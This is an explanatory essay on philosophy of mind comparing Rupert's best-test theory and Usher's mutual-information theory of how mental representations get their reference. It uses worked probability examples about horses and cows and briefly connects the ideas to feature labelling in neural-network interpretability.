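# How Rupert's and Usher's Probabilistic Theories Decide What a Representation Refers To

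## Causes, reference and two ways of being reliable

A mental representation is a state of a mind or brain that stands for something else, as a thought about horses stands for horses. Causal theories of mental content try to explain why a representation stands for one thing and not another by looking at what causes it. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed one such theory in *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), and the psychologist Marius Usher proposed another in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). Many different things can cause the same representation, and both theories compare probabilities to determine which of them it refers to. Researchers who study artificial neural networks compare very similar probabilities to decide what a part of a network responds to, so the theories' merits and faults bear on their work too.

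### Representations and their causes

Suppose an inner state *t*, perhaps the firing of a certain group of neurons, tends to occur when a person sees a horse. *t* is a type of state, so it can occur many times, just as one word can appear on many pages. Philosophers say the person "tokens" *t* each time it occurs. The extension of *t* is the set of things it refers to. If *t* is a symbol for horses, its extension contains every horse, including those the person will never meet.

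Public symbols get their reference from convention. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that "%" means percent because people have settled on using it that way. Thoughts cannot get their reference like this, since settling on a meaning already takes thoughts that are about something. An older proposal was that thoughts refer to what they resemble. Dennis Stampe, who did much to start the modern debate in 1977, illustrated the problem with resemblance using a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, yet it is of Judy, seemingly because she had the right part in producing it.

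Causes also tie signs to things where no mind is involved. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean years of growth. This kind of meaning can't be false, because if the smoke over a forest really means fire, there is a fire. But a person can think there is a horse in a field when the field is empty. Any causal theory of thought has to explain how such causal ties give rise to thoughts that can be false.

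### Why a symbol cannot refer to everything that causes it

In the simplest causal theory, everything that causes a person to token a symbol counts towards what the symbol refers to. Rupert states the theory for symbols of natural kinds, such as horses or water. For a given person, the extension of *t* contains all members of every natural kind that has ever caused that person to token *t*.

An example illustrates the problem. An imaginary subject has 1,000 encounters, each of which causes a symbol to occur. In 110 of them, the symbol is *t*.

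| Encounters with | Number | Occasions on which *t* occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 80 |
| Cows | 300 | 30 |
| Other things | 600 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 |

We would naturally say that *t* refers to horses and that the subject sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, perhaps at dusk or from far off. The simple theory implies that this description is false. Cows have caused *t*, so they belong to its extension, and the subject who tokens *t* in front of a cow has made no mistake. This result doesn't depend on how often horses or cows cause *t*. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, explains that misrepresentation troubles causal theories because an erroneous occurrence has a cause just as a correct one does. If everything that causes *t* belongs to its extension, no occurrence of *t* can be wrong.

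The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made this difficulty famous, called it the disjunction problem. A disjunction is an "or" statement, and the simple theory gives *t* the extension "horses or cows", or a longer list if other things have also triggered *t*. The problem is to explain why *t* refers to horses alone.

The disjunction problem depends less on the word "or" than its name suggests. *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, by the philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober, discusses a frog that shoots out its tongue at flies and also at beebees, which are small pellets. We can ask why the frog's neural state means "fly" and not "fly or beebee", but we can equally ask why it doesn't mean "dark object". Both alternatives are wider readings that would turn the frog's errors into successes. The problem can also arise when there is no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's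 *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. That person believes nothing false, but a causal theory must still explain why the thought refers to dogs and not to the question that prompted it.

### Why a symbol cannot refer to every link in the chain

A horse causes *t* indirectly. Light from the horse forms an image on the retina, the retina sets off activity further inside the brain, and *t* occurs at the end of the series. The retinal image is as much a cause of *t* as the horse is, and so is the person who let the horse into the field by leaving the gate open. The distality problem is to explain why *t* refers to the horse and not to a nearer or farther link in the same causal chain.

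The simple theory provides no way to choose among the links in the causal chain. Rupert's wording may rule out some links, but only through its limit to natural kinds, not through causation. A common repair for causal theories counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, with good light, a clear view and a sober observer. This handles cows at dusk quite well, but it doesn't rule out the retinal image, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, lies between the animal and the symbol even in the best light.

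Roche and Sober draw the two problems as two lines that cross at the thing the symbol ought to refer to. With horses in place of their letters, the drawing looks like this:

```
                      a horse or a cow
                             ⇑
an open gate   →          a horse          →   a retinal image   →   t
                             ⇑
                       a brown horse
```

The single arrows stand for causation and run from earlier to later events. The double arrows stand for logical entailment. If a brown horse is there, then a horse is there, and if a horse is there, then a horse or a cow is there. The disjunction problem is how to choose among descriptions of what is present at one moment, which are arranged vertically in the drawing. The distality problem is how to choose among events at different moments, which run from left to right.

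This difference matters for any theory that uses probabilities. If one description entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first, whatever the world is like. No such rule holds between a horse and a retinal image. A good photograph can produce the image with no horse there, and a horse in a dark stable produces no image. The facts therefore determine whether the horse or the image has the closer statistical tie to *t*, and a measure that works well for descriptions related by entailment may work badly for causes in a chain, or the reverse. For this reason Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask that a theory handle both problems together. Much of the case against Rupert and Usher comes from a proof in that paper about the nearest cause in a chain.

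They require only that a theory allow some representations to refer to things outside the body, and allow that error is sometimes possible. Some representations may well refer to states of the retina, and some beliefs may be of a type that is never false.

### Two directions of reliability

The debate uses conditional probabilities in two directions, and a distinction the philosopher Hartry Field drew in 1990 separates them. P(A|B) is the probability of A given B or, in a tally like the one above, the share of B-occasions that are also A-occasions.

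Head-to-world reliability is measured by P(*K*|*t*), the probability that a member of the kind *K* is present and acting on the subject, given that *t* occurs. Rupert describes the perfect case as "if it's in your head, then it's in the world". World-to-head reliability is measured by P(*t*|*K*), the probability that *t* occurs, given that a *K* is present. The perfect case is "if it's in the world, then you notice it". Roche and Sober give a fuller version, with two error rates for each kind of reliability, because a subject can also go wrong by believing that no *K* is present. Rupert and Usher need only the two probabilities above.

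For horses, the imaginary subject's figures are:

P(*t*|horse) = 80/100 = 0.80

P(horse|*t*) = 80/110 ≈ 0.73

Both rates count the same 80 occasions, but the world-to-head rate divides them by all the encounters with horses, and the head-to-world rate divides them by all the occurrences of *t*. The world-to-head rate, 0.80, is therefore the probability that *t* will occur when a horse has just crossed the subject's path. A scientist who could observe only that *t* had occurred, perhaps with an electrode, would need the head-to-world rate, 0.73, to judge how likely it was that a horse was the cause.

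Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for turning a conditional probability round, connects them. Horses make up a tenth of the encounters and *t* occurs in 11 percent of them, so

P(horse|*t*) = P(*t*|horse) × P(horse) / P(*t*) = 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 0.73.

The head-to-world rate therefore depends on how common each kind of thing is. If the subject moves to dairy country, where there are many more cows for each horse, but reacts to horses and cows exactly as before, P(horse|*t*) falls while P(*t*|horse) stays at 0.80.

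Either rate can be high while the other is very low. A symbol that occurred at every encounter with anything would never miss a horse, but its occurrence would be no evidence that a horse was there. If a symbol occurred only once, in front of a horse, it would have a perfect head-to-world record and miss nearly every horse. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues, in work Rupert discusses at some length, that which kind of reliability an animal needs depends on the consequences of its mistakes. If food is scarce and attacking the wrong animal does no harm, a predator does best with a symbol for prey that seldom misses, even if it often gives false alarms. If the wrong animal might eat the predator, it needs a symbol that seldom occurs without prey. Godfrey-Smith holds that, except in very forgiving surroundings, an animal has to give up some of one kind of reliability to get more of the other.

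Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, call these two quantities precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the retrieved documents that are relevant, which lecture notes from the University of Cambridge also write as P(relevant|retrieved). *Retrieval Evaluation*, by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, defines recall as the fraction of the relevant documents that the system has retrieved. If we treat *t* as a detector of horses, an occurrence of *t* counts as a retrieval and the presence of a horse counts as relevance. Precision is then P(horse|*t*), the head-to-world rate, and recall is P(*t*|horse), the world-to-head rate. The subject detects horses with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.80. If we instead treat horses as a sign of *t*, the two names swap.

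These scores apply to neural networks through features and their labels. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of a network's activations, that researchers treat as one unit of representation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a common way to find such directions: train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from just a few of them. A label is a short description of what the feature responds to, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses that it is a hypothesis. In the tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from example texts, and another tried to predict from that description alone where the feature would fire.

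### From reliability to reference

Philosophers had tried to explain reference with such probabilities well before Rupert and Usher. Fred Dretske's 1981 theory used the head-to-world direction. It held that a state carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give two reasons why informational theories lost much of their support because of this requirement. Hardly anything in nature makes anything else certain, and a symbol that occurs only when its object is present cannot misrepresent, which was also the problem with the simple causal theory. Dretske tried to avoid these difficulties by imposing the requirement only during a period of learning, after which mistakes become possible, but Artiga and Sebastián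 think that the same difficulties reappear within the learning period.

An argument that Fodor published in 1984 rules out the weaker theory that *t* refers to whatever has the highest head-to-world rate, even if that rate falls short of certainty. Thirty of the subject's *t*s occur without a horse, but none occurs without a horse or a cow, so "horses or cows" has a higher rate than "horses". Better eyesight could at most produce a tie, if the subject never erred, because wherever there is a horse there is also a horse or a cow. A theory that compares probabilities must therefore compare ones other than head-to-world rates, or exclude "horses or cows" from the candidates.

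Rupert holds that *t* refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing *t*. Efficiency here is a version of the world-to-head rate. Usher holds that *t* refers to whichever of its possible causes shares the most mutual information with it. Mutual information measures how much the occurrence of one thing raises the probability of another.

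## Rupert's best-test criterion

Rupert calls his proposal the best test theory because it starts from the idea that a symbol refers to the natural kind it is the best test for. The theory's first principle, BT1, applies to a natural-kind symbol *t* that is atomic, meaning that it has no other natural-kind symbols as parts, when the subject has no intention that settles what *t* is to refer to. Under BT1, *t* refers to the members of a natural kind *K* if and only if *K*s are more efficient at causing *t* in that subject than the members of any other natural kind.

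Rupert's theory is about symbols in a "language of thought", a system in which inner symbols combine into thoughts somewhat as words combine into sentences. Artiga and Sebastián treat it as a theory of representational states in general, since their criticisms don't depend on what does the representing.

The condition about intentions excludes most familiar examples of symbols. Intentions, like conventions, presuppose thoughts that already refer. Rupert objects similarly to the view that a symbol refers to whatever matches a list of features, so that "bird" refers to things that fly, sing and live in trees. The symbols for flying and singing would need extensions first, and eventually some symbols must get theirs in another way. He intends BT1 for these basic symbols.

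Rupert's most likely candidate for a symbol that BT1 covers is the one an infant uses to recognise and handle objects. He calls it "object" only for the reader's convenience, because the theory cannot identify a symbol by its extension before determining that extension. The infant seems to have no conscious intentions about what "object" should refer to. A physics student who learns about phase changes in matter probably does, in which case BT1 no longer applies to the student's symbol. For most adults, BT1 probably does not cover even "horse", the paper's main example. Rupert expected to add further principles, starting with BT2, for symbols whose reference depends partly on intentions.

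Implicit intentions might lie behind the infant's symbol too. In David Marr's theory of vision, the brain finds the edge of an object by detecting a pattern in the firing of retinal cells. One could regard that pattern as part of an unconscious intention about "object", and BT1 would then seem to apply to the pattern instead. Rupert leaves it to psychologists to decide whether such patterns have extensions, and on his view they do if psychologists can explain more by assuming so.

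### How to calculate a success rate

Rupert measures efficiency with a function of four things: a kind *K*, a subject *S*, a symbol *t* and a time *m*. Its value, the success rate, is a fraction between 0 and 1:

success rate = (occasions on which *K*s have caused *S* to token *t*) / (occasions on which *K*s have caused *S* to token any symbol at all)

The count covers the subject's actual history up to *m*. If *K*s have caused the subject to token some symbol or other on 100 occasions, and *t* occurred on 45 of them, the success rate is 0.45. If *K*s have never caused any symbol in the subject, the fraction is undefined (0/0), and Rupert stipulates that the rate is 0. A kind the subject has never come across therefore can't be the extension of *t* under BT1.

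One encounter usually causes a person to token several symbols, as when someone who sees a horse tokens "horse", "brown" and "large" together. Rupert counts this as one occasion in the denominator and, if *t* is among the symbols, one in the numerator. Tokening "brown" as well as "horse" therefore doesn't lower the success rate of horses for "horse". A herd that causes *t* also counts once, although he concedes that this ignores any extra contribution the group might make. A person need not be conscious of tokening a symbol. If the symbol has even a slight effect on later thinking, such as making a related word easier to recognise, Rupert sees no obvious reason to deny that it occurred.

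Horses the subject fails to notice don't count toward the success rate. Suppose that another 100 horses walk past behind the imaginary subject's back without causing any symbol. The probability of *t* given that a horse is present falls from 80/100 to 80/200, or 0.40, but the success rate stays at 0.80. The success rate is a world-to-head rate that leaves out unnoticed encounters. Roche and Sober simplify it to P(*t*|*K*) when they discuss Rupert, which makes no difference in the original example because each of the 1,000 encounters causes some symbol.

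A high success rate is compatible with a very low head-to-world rate. Rupert supposes that horses may cause only 5 percent of his tokenings of "horse", and that the rest come from conversations about horses and from trains of thought. But when a horse causes him to token anything, "horse" is almost always among the symbols, so the success rate of horses is probably above 99 percent. BT1 places no requirement on the head-to-world rate, even when false alarms would seriously harm the animal, which makes it vulnerable to Godfrey-Smith's argument about payoffs.

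The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an imaginary log of a subject's encounters to distinguish the most frequent cause of a symbol from the most efficient one. Members of kind *K*1 trigger the symbol in four encounters out of six, members of *K*2 in three out of three, and members of *K*3 in one out of four. *K*1 is the most frequent cause, but *K*2 is the most efficient because its members trigger the symbol at the highest rate, so the entry concludes that the symbol means *K*2.

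With so few encounters, that conclusion may be premature. Rupert wants the winning rate to be significantly higher than the others and suggests the usual statistical standards as a guide. If *K*1 and *K*2 were equally efficient and seven of their nine encounters triggered the symbol, all three *K*2 encounters would be among the seven about 42 percent of the time by chance. BT1 needs the significance requirement because a single accident can produce a perfect success rate. If the imaginary subject had met one donkey and taken it for a horse, donkeys' success rate would be 1/1, and without a test of significance *t* would refer to donkeys.

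### Disjunctions and the natural-kinds-only assumption

The imaginary subject's encounters give these success rates for *t*. For the last two rows, suppose the only cows the subject met at dusk were the 30 that caused *t*.

| Candidate | Encounters | Occasions on which *t* occurs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Cows | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Horses or cows | 400 | 110 | 0.275 |
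| Cows at dusk | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Horses, or cows at dusk | 130 | 110 | 0.846 |

Among whole kinds, horses have by far the highest success rate in causing *t*. A cow that causes *t* is therefore not in the extension of *t*, and the subject has made a mistake, a result the simple causal theory could not deliver. Meeting more cows would not change this, since success rates, like other world-to-head rates, don't depend on how common a kind is.

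"Horses or cows" also loses, although Fodor's argument showed that it always does at least as well as "horses" on the head-to-world rate. The success rate of two kinds taken together is an average of their separate rates, weighted by the number of encounters with each:

0.275 = (100/400) × 0.80 + (300/400) × 0.10

An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so adding a less efficient kind always lowers the rate. Roche and Sober give a probability distribution with the same pattern, in which the probability of the symbol is 1 given *X*, about 0.33 given *X* or *Y*, and about 0.15 given *Y*. Since *X* has the highest value, they conclude that the highest-probability theory can handle the disjunction problem even without Rupert's restriction to natural kinds.

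A note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether he needs the restriction. It argues that if dogs are more efficient than foxes at causing a symbol, then dogs and foxes together are less efficient than dogs, so efficiency alone excludes the disjunction. This is correct for foxes as a whole, but not necessarily for the disjunction that causes the trouble, "dog, or fox on a dark night at a distance", because foxes seen in those conditions may be very efficient at causing the symbol. The last two rows of the table show the same problem with cows. Cows at dusk have a perfect success rate, and adding them to the horses raises the rate from 0.80 to 0.846. If "horses, or cows at dusk" were a permissible extension, the test would choose it over "horses", and the subject's mistakes would again count as successes.

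Rupert saw this difficulty and concluded that BT1 solves the disjunction problem only with the natural-kinds-only assumption, which limits the candidates to natural kinds. He defines natural kinds liberally, as any kinds that researchers in the successful non-intentional sciences find interesting and useful. These sciences, such as chemistry and biology, don't explain events by what anyone's thoughts are about.

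His main argument for the assumption is about how to explain reference in the vocabulary of these sciences. In his view, the philosopher starts with two lists: types of inner symbol, described without mentioning their meaning, and natural kinds, as determined by the non-intentional sciences alone. The philosopher then looks for a causal relation between items on the two lists that is sufficiently like reference. "Horses, or cows at dusk" is not on the list of kinds, so it is never considered as a possible referent of *t*.

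Many classes that we can describe in purely physical terms still don't belong on the list. Rupert's example is the class of all solid objects that have ever shattered a car windscreen. Someone could in principle identify its members without using any notion of meaning, but no science generalises about it. The class of everything that has ever caused *t* fails for the same reason.

The argument is a reasonable account of where a reductive project should start, but it doesn't establish that the subject's symbol refers to something on the list. Rupert relies more on psychology to establish this. Cognitive psychologists generally assume that natural-kind symbols refer to homogeneous kinds, and he holds that this assumption lets them explain more. Throughout, he judges theories of extension by whether they assign the extensions that successful psychological explanations need. These include everyday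 explanations, as when we explain a holiday on a ranch by saying that John was thinking about horses.

If an appeal to better psychology can exclude strange disjunctions, it might also seem to license simply declaring that "horse" refers to horses and "cow" to cows, which would make BT1 unnecessary. Rupert replies that a long series of such declarations would not explain what all these pairs of symbols and kinds have in common, and BT1 is meant to explain this. The natural-kinds-only assumption is a single choice of framework, so there is no series of choices to unify, and the success of work within the framework is enough to justify it.

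The reply seems sound, but Rupert doesn't argue independently that psychology does better with natural kinds alone. He observes that if psychology doesn't, philosophers have much less reason to want a solution to the disjunction problem. He also suggests that natural-kind symbols may have evolved to refer to homogeneous kinds, because people gain from treating some of their tokenings as mistakes and looking again. He puts less weight on this suggestion than on the reductive argument.

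The list of natural kinds is disputed. Biologists define species in several competing ways, and some philosophers think a species is more like one scattered individual than a kind. Rupert is willing to count the species from each definition as natural kinds if biologists have good reason to use them all. This would only mean calculating more success rates. He adds that the dispute may not affect BT1 much, since infants learn early to tell living things from lifeless ones without singling out any species.

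It is harder to say which symbols the assumption covers. Suppose chairs trigger an infant's symbol 90 percent of the time and wood triggers it 20 percent of the time, more often than any other natural kind does. BT1 implies that the symbol refers to wood if it is a natural-kind symbol. Otherwise, BT1 doesn't apply and the symbol may well refer to chairs. Someone applying BT1 therefore has to classify the symbol before knowing what it refers to. Children begin to treat terms for natural kinds differently from terms for artefacts at around four or five, but Rupert expects the symbols that BT1 covers to emerge in the first two or three years. He treats the separate class of natural-kind symbols as an idealisation and leaves it to other work to explain how a symbol comes to belong to that class.

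### Causes that are always present

Success rates depend on which things count as causes of *t*. Rupert doesn't offer an analysis of causation, but he proposes a counterfactual test: a member of *K* caused *t* on a given occasion if and only if the subject would not have tokened *t* then had that member not affected the subject. He applies the same test to groups through their members.

The test is liberal. Retinal images pass it as easily as horses do, which makes the natural-kinds-only assumption important for the distality problem too. The subject's own heart also passes it on every occasion, since the subject could not think without a heartbeat, so one might expect every symbol to refer to hearts.

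Rupert answers that the heart's success rate is low because it contributes to every tokening of every symbol, so every tokening counts in the denominator. The imaginary subject's heart contributed to all 1,000 tokenings, and *t* occurred in 110 of them, so the success rate of hearts for *t* is 0.11. That is slightly higher than the rate for cows but far below the 0.80 for horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar reply for the drug LSD, which is a good candidate for a chemical kind. If the drug triggers different symbols on different occasions, its rate for any one of them will be low. For people who never take it, it has no success rate above 0, because Rupert's calculation uses only actual interactions. He leaves open whether some cases also call for merely possible ones.

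This answer creates a new problem for the symbol "heart". Hearts contribute to every tokening of every symbol, so their success rate for "heart" is low too. Rupert replies that the rate need not be high, as long as it is significantly higher than that of any other natural kind. He doubts that anyone's symbol for hearts really gets its extension this way, since people who think about hearts usually have intentions that help fix its reference. He wants to show only that BT1 allows it.

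Rupert's own causal test makes even the possibility doubtful. Hearts, lungs and blood are equally necessary for thought, so the test counts each as a cause of every tokening. If 5 of a subject's 1,000 tokenings are of "heart", all three have a success rate of 5/1,000 for that term. Seeing a heart on a butcher's counter doesn't break the tie, because hearts already count as a cause of that tokening. Any kind with a special connection to "heart" would have a higher success rate. If stethoscopes were a natural kind, and made the subject token "heart" one time in ten, "heart" would refer to stethoscopes. Rupert could avoid these results by narrowing the test to exclude standing conditions of thought, but he would have to do so without appealing to what the symbol is about.

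Questions also cause trouble for Rupert's criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a small child who has often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has seen few pigs. The question almost always makes the child think of a pig, but real pigs do so less reliably because the child doesn't always recognise them. The question therefore has a higher success rate than pigs, so if it belongs to a natural kind, the criterion implies that the child's symbol refers to the question.

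The entry assumes that questions are a linguistic natural kind. Rupert could contest this, because his list admits only kinds from non-intentional sciences, and linguists seem to rely on an utterance's meaning when they classify it as a question. He would find it harder to exclude the sound pattern if a science of speech sounds used it. BT1 also might not apply to a child who already understands the question, since the child may have intentions about the symbol. Either reply weakens the objection, but neither relies on comparing success rates.

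### Kinds within kinds

Most things belong to several natural kinds at once. A tiger is also a mammal, and a piece of gold is also a piece of a chemical element. So someone who points at a tiger and decides that a symbol will refer to "that kind" hasn't settled which kind the symbol refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the symbol could refer to the animal as a tiger or as a mammal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny proposed that the speaker picks out the kind with a description, but the terms in the description must already refer to something. Rupert wants a solution that could work for an infant who doesn't yet have any terms that refer.

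Success rates give a reason to say that "tiger" refers to tigers rather than to mammals. Tigers usually cause "tiger", but mammals often cause other symbols without causing "tiger", so their success rate is much lower. If horses and cows were the only mammals the imaginary subject had met, mammals would have a success rate of 0.275 for *t*, the same as "horses or cows", compared with 0.80 for horses.

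The same reasoning seems to favour still narrower classes. Stereotypical-looking tigers presumably cause "tiger" more reliably than tigers in general. The same is true of almost any kind, because its success rate is an average over its members. Unless all of them are equally effective, some subset has a higher rate than the whole. A referee for the journal raised a version of this objection, and Rupert gives three replies.

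The most direct is that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind and so are not a candidate. He also argues that even if they were, BT1 could still give the right extension once he refines it to allow for truly disjunctive extensions. Jade is the standard example. The word covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a symbol for jade might respond about equally well to both. Rupert lets a symbol refer to the members of several kinds together when it meets three conditions:

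- Two or more natural kinds have equal or roughly equal success rates for the symbol.
- No other natural kind has a substantially higher rate.
- There is a substantial gap between the rates of these leading kinds and the rates below them.

If stereotypical tigers and tigers in general have the highest values, and those values are close, both groups belong to the extension, and together they make up all the tigers. The conditions don't add cows to the extension of the imaginary subject's *t*, since 0.10 is far below 0.80. But Rupert gives no figures for "roughly equal" or "substantial", so the refinement gives a definite result only in clear cases.

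His remaining reply is that it may not matter if the basic symbol does refer only to stereotypical tigers. He sees no good psychological explanation that requires it to refer to all tigers. This reply is consistent with his standard for judging theories of extension, but it implies that a person who tokened "tiger" at the sight of an unusually pale tiger would be making a mistake.

The symbol "mammal" raises the converse problem. If the subject believes that tigers are mammals, a tiger that causes "tiger" also causes "mammal", so tigers may have as high a success rate for "mammal" as mammals do. Rupert accepts this. By the three conditions, "mammal" then refers to mammals and tigers, but this adds no animals to its reference because all tigers are mammals.

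Rupert first uses BT1 to determine which animals the symbol "mammal" refers to. He then takes its content to be the natural kind that all and only those animals share, which is mammal. This is his answer to a possible objection that being a mammal is still a different property from being a tiger or a mammal, and that "mammal" should express only the simpler one.

This solution works only if tigers and mammals have nearly the same rate, and they may not. Suppose the subject has met only two kinds of mammal. Tigers have caused "mammal" in 95 of 100 encounters, and whales, which the subject tends to take for fish, in 2 of 10. The rate for mammals is 97/110, or 0.88, which is perhaps close enough to the 0.95 for tigers. Now suppose the subject lives by the sea and has met 100 whales, 20 of which caused "mammal". The subject reacts to each kind of animal as before, but the rate for mammals drops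 to 115/200, or 0.575, and "mammal" refers to tigers alone. Although success rates do not depend on how common a kind is, the rate for a broad kind still depends on how often the subject meets each narrower kind within it.

Rupert discusses a similar case in which some types of dog have high success rates for "dog" and others have very low ones. He says BT1 would then assign only the types with high rates to "dog". He expects one of the later principles to restore the rest, because the subject intends "dog" to refer to a kind that includes all the samples, and dogs have the highest success rate of the kinds that do. An infant without such intentions can't use this remedy. Yet the infant's "object", Rupert's most likely example of a symbol that BT1 covers, is about as broad as a symbol can be.

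Another referee suggested a case that is difficult for the restriction to natural kinds. A male chimpanzee might have a symbol that we would want to say refers to female chimps with oestrus swelling, which accompanies the fertile period. Rupert suspects that any such symbol would be a compound, in which case BT1 would apply only to its parts, and he distrusts arguments from animal cognition. But if the symbol is atomic, he would count the overlap of two or more natural kinds as a natural kind where the non-intentional sciences support it. Female chimps with oestrus swelling would qualify because reproduction is a biological matter. He is uneasy with this answer because it seems to lead to "an unacceptable promiscuity" about natural kinds, in which critics could look for an overlap that beats the extension a symbol ought to have.

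We can construct such a case from the running example. Suppose that 60 of the subject's 100 encounters with horses were with adults, which caused *t* 57 times, and 40 were with foals, which caused it 23 times. Adult horses have a success rate of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for horses overall. Unless these rates count as roughly equal, *t* refers only to adult horses, and the subject is mistaken whenever a foal causes it. Biologists are interested in the difference between adult and young animals at least as much as in oestrus swelling, though they may have no interest in stereotypical tigers. If Rupert admits the chimpanzee's kind, it is hard to see how he could exclude adult horses.

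## Usher's mutual-information account

Usher takes mutual information from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. When Usher restated his theory in 2004, he required the referent of *t* both to share the most mutual information with *t* and to be able to cause it. Candidate referents can be individuals, substances or classes of things.

The causal requirement gives reference a direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Although *t* refers to horses and not the reverse, each carries exactly as much information about the other. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, treats this mismatch as a challenge for any attempt to derive meaning from correlation. Usher's theory can meet this challenge because horses cause *t*, but *t* doesn't cause horses.

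### How the two conditions follow from mutual information

The mutual information between two particular events compares the probability of one event, given the other, with its probability overall:

mutual information of *K* and *t* = log [P(*t*|*K*) / P(*t*)]

The result is positive if the presence of a *K* makes *t* more likely, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes *t* less likely. Isaac traces the measure to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Turing's team needed to know how strongly a piece of coded German text counted for or against a guess about the settings of the Enigma machine.

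With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The imaginary subject tokens *t* in 11 percent of all encounters, so the scores are:

horses: log₂(0.80/0.11) ≈ 2.86 bits

horses or cows: log₂(0.275/0.11) ≈ 1.32 bits

cows: log₂(0.10/0.11) ≈ −0.14 bits

Cows cause 30 of the 110 tokens, but their score is negative because the subject is slightly less likely to token *t* in front of a cow than on an average encounter.

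Bayes' theorem gives a second way to write the same quantity. If we divide both sides of the theorem by P(*K*), we get

P(*K*|*t*) / P(*K*) = P(*t*|*K*) / P(*t*).

For horses, both sides come to about 7.27. Usher uses the right-hand form to compare items and the left-hand form to compare symbols. Artiga and Sebastián reconstruct the theory as two conditions, which both have to hold if *t* is to represent *K*:

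- **The item condition:** P(*t*|*K*) is higher for *K* than for any other item.
- **The symbol condition:** P(*K*|*t*) is higher for *t* than for any other symbol.

We can drop the logarithm because it never changes the order of two numbers. When we compare items for a single symbol, P(*t*) is the same in every ratio, so the item with the highest P(*t*|*K*) has the highest mutual information. When we compare symbols for a single item, P(*K*) is the same in every ratio, so the symbol with the highest P(*K*|*t*) has the highest mutual information.

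Usher warns against reversing the conditioning and ranking items by P(*K*|*t*). Common items would then gain an advantage just for being common, and "horses or cows" would beat "horses", as Fodor showed. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had proposed a theory of this type. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) describes it as the view that an inner event represents whatever has the highest probability given that event. Ranking symbols by P(*t*|*K*) would be no better. A symbol that occurred at every encounter would have a probability of 1 given any item, so it would be the best symbol for everything, but its mutual information with every item would be log(1/1), or zero.

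Usher's informal summaries can suggest the wrong probability. In the abstract of *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, he writes that a concept represents the class of objects "most likely to have caused it", which sounds like the class with the highest P(*K*|*t*). He adds that mutual information specifies what this means. The two readings agree if all the candidates are equally common. If the subject met horses and cows equally often, horses would cause eight of every nine tokens of *t*, so *t* would refer to horses on both readings.

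### The same ranking as Rupert's

The item condition ranks items exactly as Rupert's success rate does, provided that the candidates and the probabilities are the same. Suppose we estimate the probabilities from the subject's actual encounters and count only those that caused some symbol. P(*t*|*K*) is then the success rate of *K*s for *t*. By the Bayesian identity above, whichever form of mutual information we start from, horses score higher than cows if and only if

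P(*t*|horse) / P(*t*) > P(*t*|cow) / P(*t*).

P(*t*) is positive and appears on both sides, so this holds if and only if P(*t*|horse) > P(*t*|cow). The same argument works for any two items. The size of the gap also depends only on the success rates. The value for horses is exactly 3 bits higher than the value for cows because 0.80 is 2³ times 0.10.

Information theory therefore does not help the item condition distinguish between candidates that BT1 cannot. Artiga and Sebastián accordingly treat Rupert's theory as the item condition alone, limited to natural kinds. The item condition also has the same difficulties with narrow classes as Rupert's theory. Adult horses, which caused *t* in 57 of 60 encounters, score 3.11 bits, more than horses in general.

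### Mutual information between events and between variables

The scores so far are pointwise, which means that each concerns one pair of events, such as the presence of a horse and the occurrence of *t*. Shannon's standard measure concerns two variables. One variable might record whether a horse is present or absent, and the other whether *t* occurs or not. These have four combinations, and the average mutual information is the mean of their pointwise scores, with each score weighted by how often its combination occurs. For horses, in the order horse with *t*, horse without *t*, *t* without a horse, and neither, this gives

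0.08 × 2.86 + 0.02 × (−2.15) + 0.03 × (−1.72) + 0.87 × 0.12 ≈ 0.24 bits.

The average can't be negative, and it can rank candidates in a different order:

| Candidate | Pointwise score (bits) | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cows at dusk | 3.18 | 0.10 |
| Horses, or cows at dusk | 2.94 | 0.42 |
| Horses | 2.86 | 0.24 |
| Horses or cows | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| Cows | −0.14 | 0.0003 |

Cows at dusk have the highest pointwise score because they always cause *t*. Their average score is much lower because it also counts the 80 occasions when *t* occurred without them. The highest average score still doesn't go to the natural answer, but to "horses, or cows at dusk". This disjunction covers every token of *t*, so all the subject's mistakes would count as correct.

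Artiga and Sebastián reconstruct Usher's theory as using pointwise mutual information. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a later theory, maxMI, that uses the average. On maxMI, a representation's content is the item that shares the most average mutual information with it, out of the items that could help explain what the system does. An average suits Heemskerk's purpose because it covers the many rates at which a neuron can fire and the many possible distances between a face's eyes, while a pointwise score covers only one rate and one distance.

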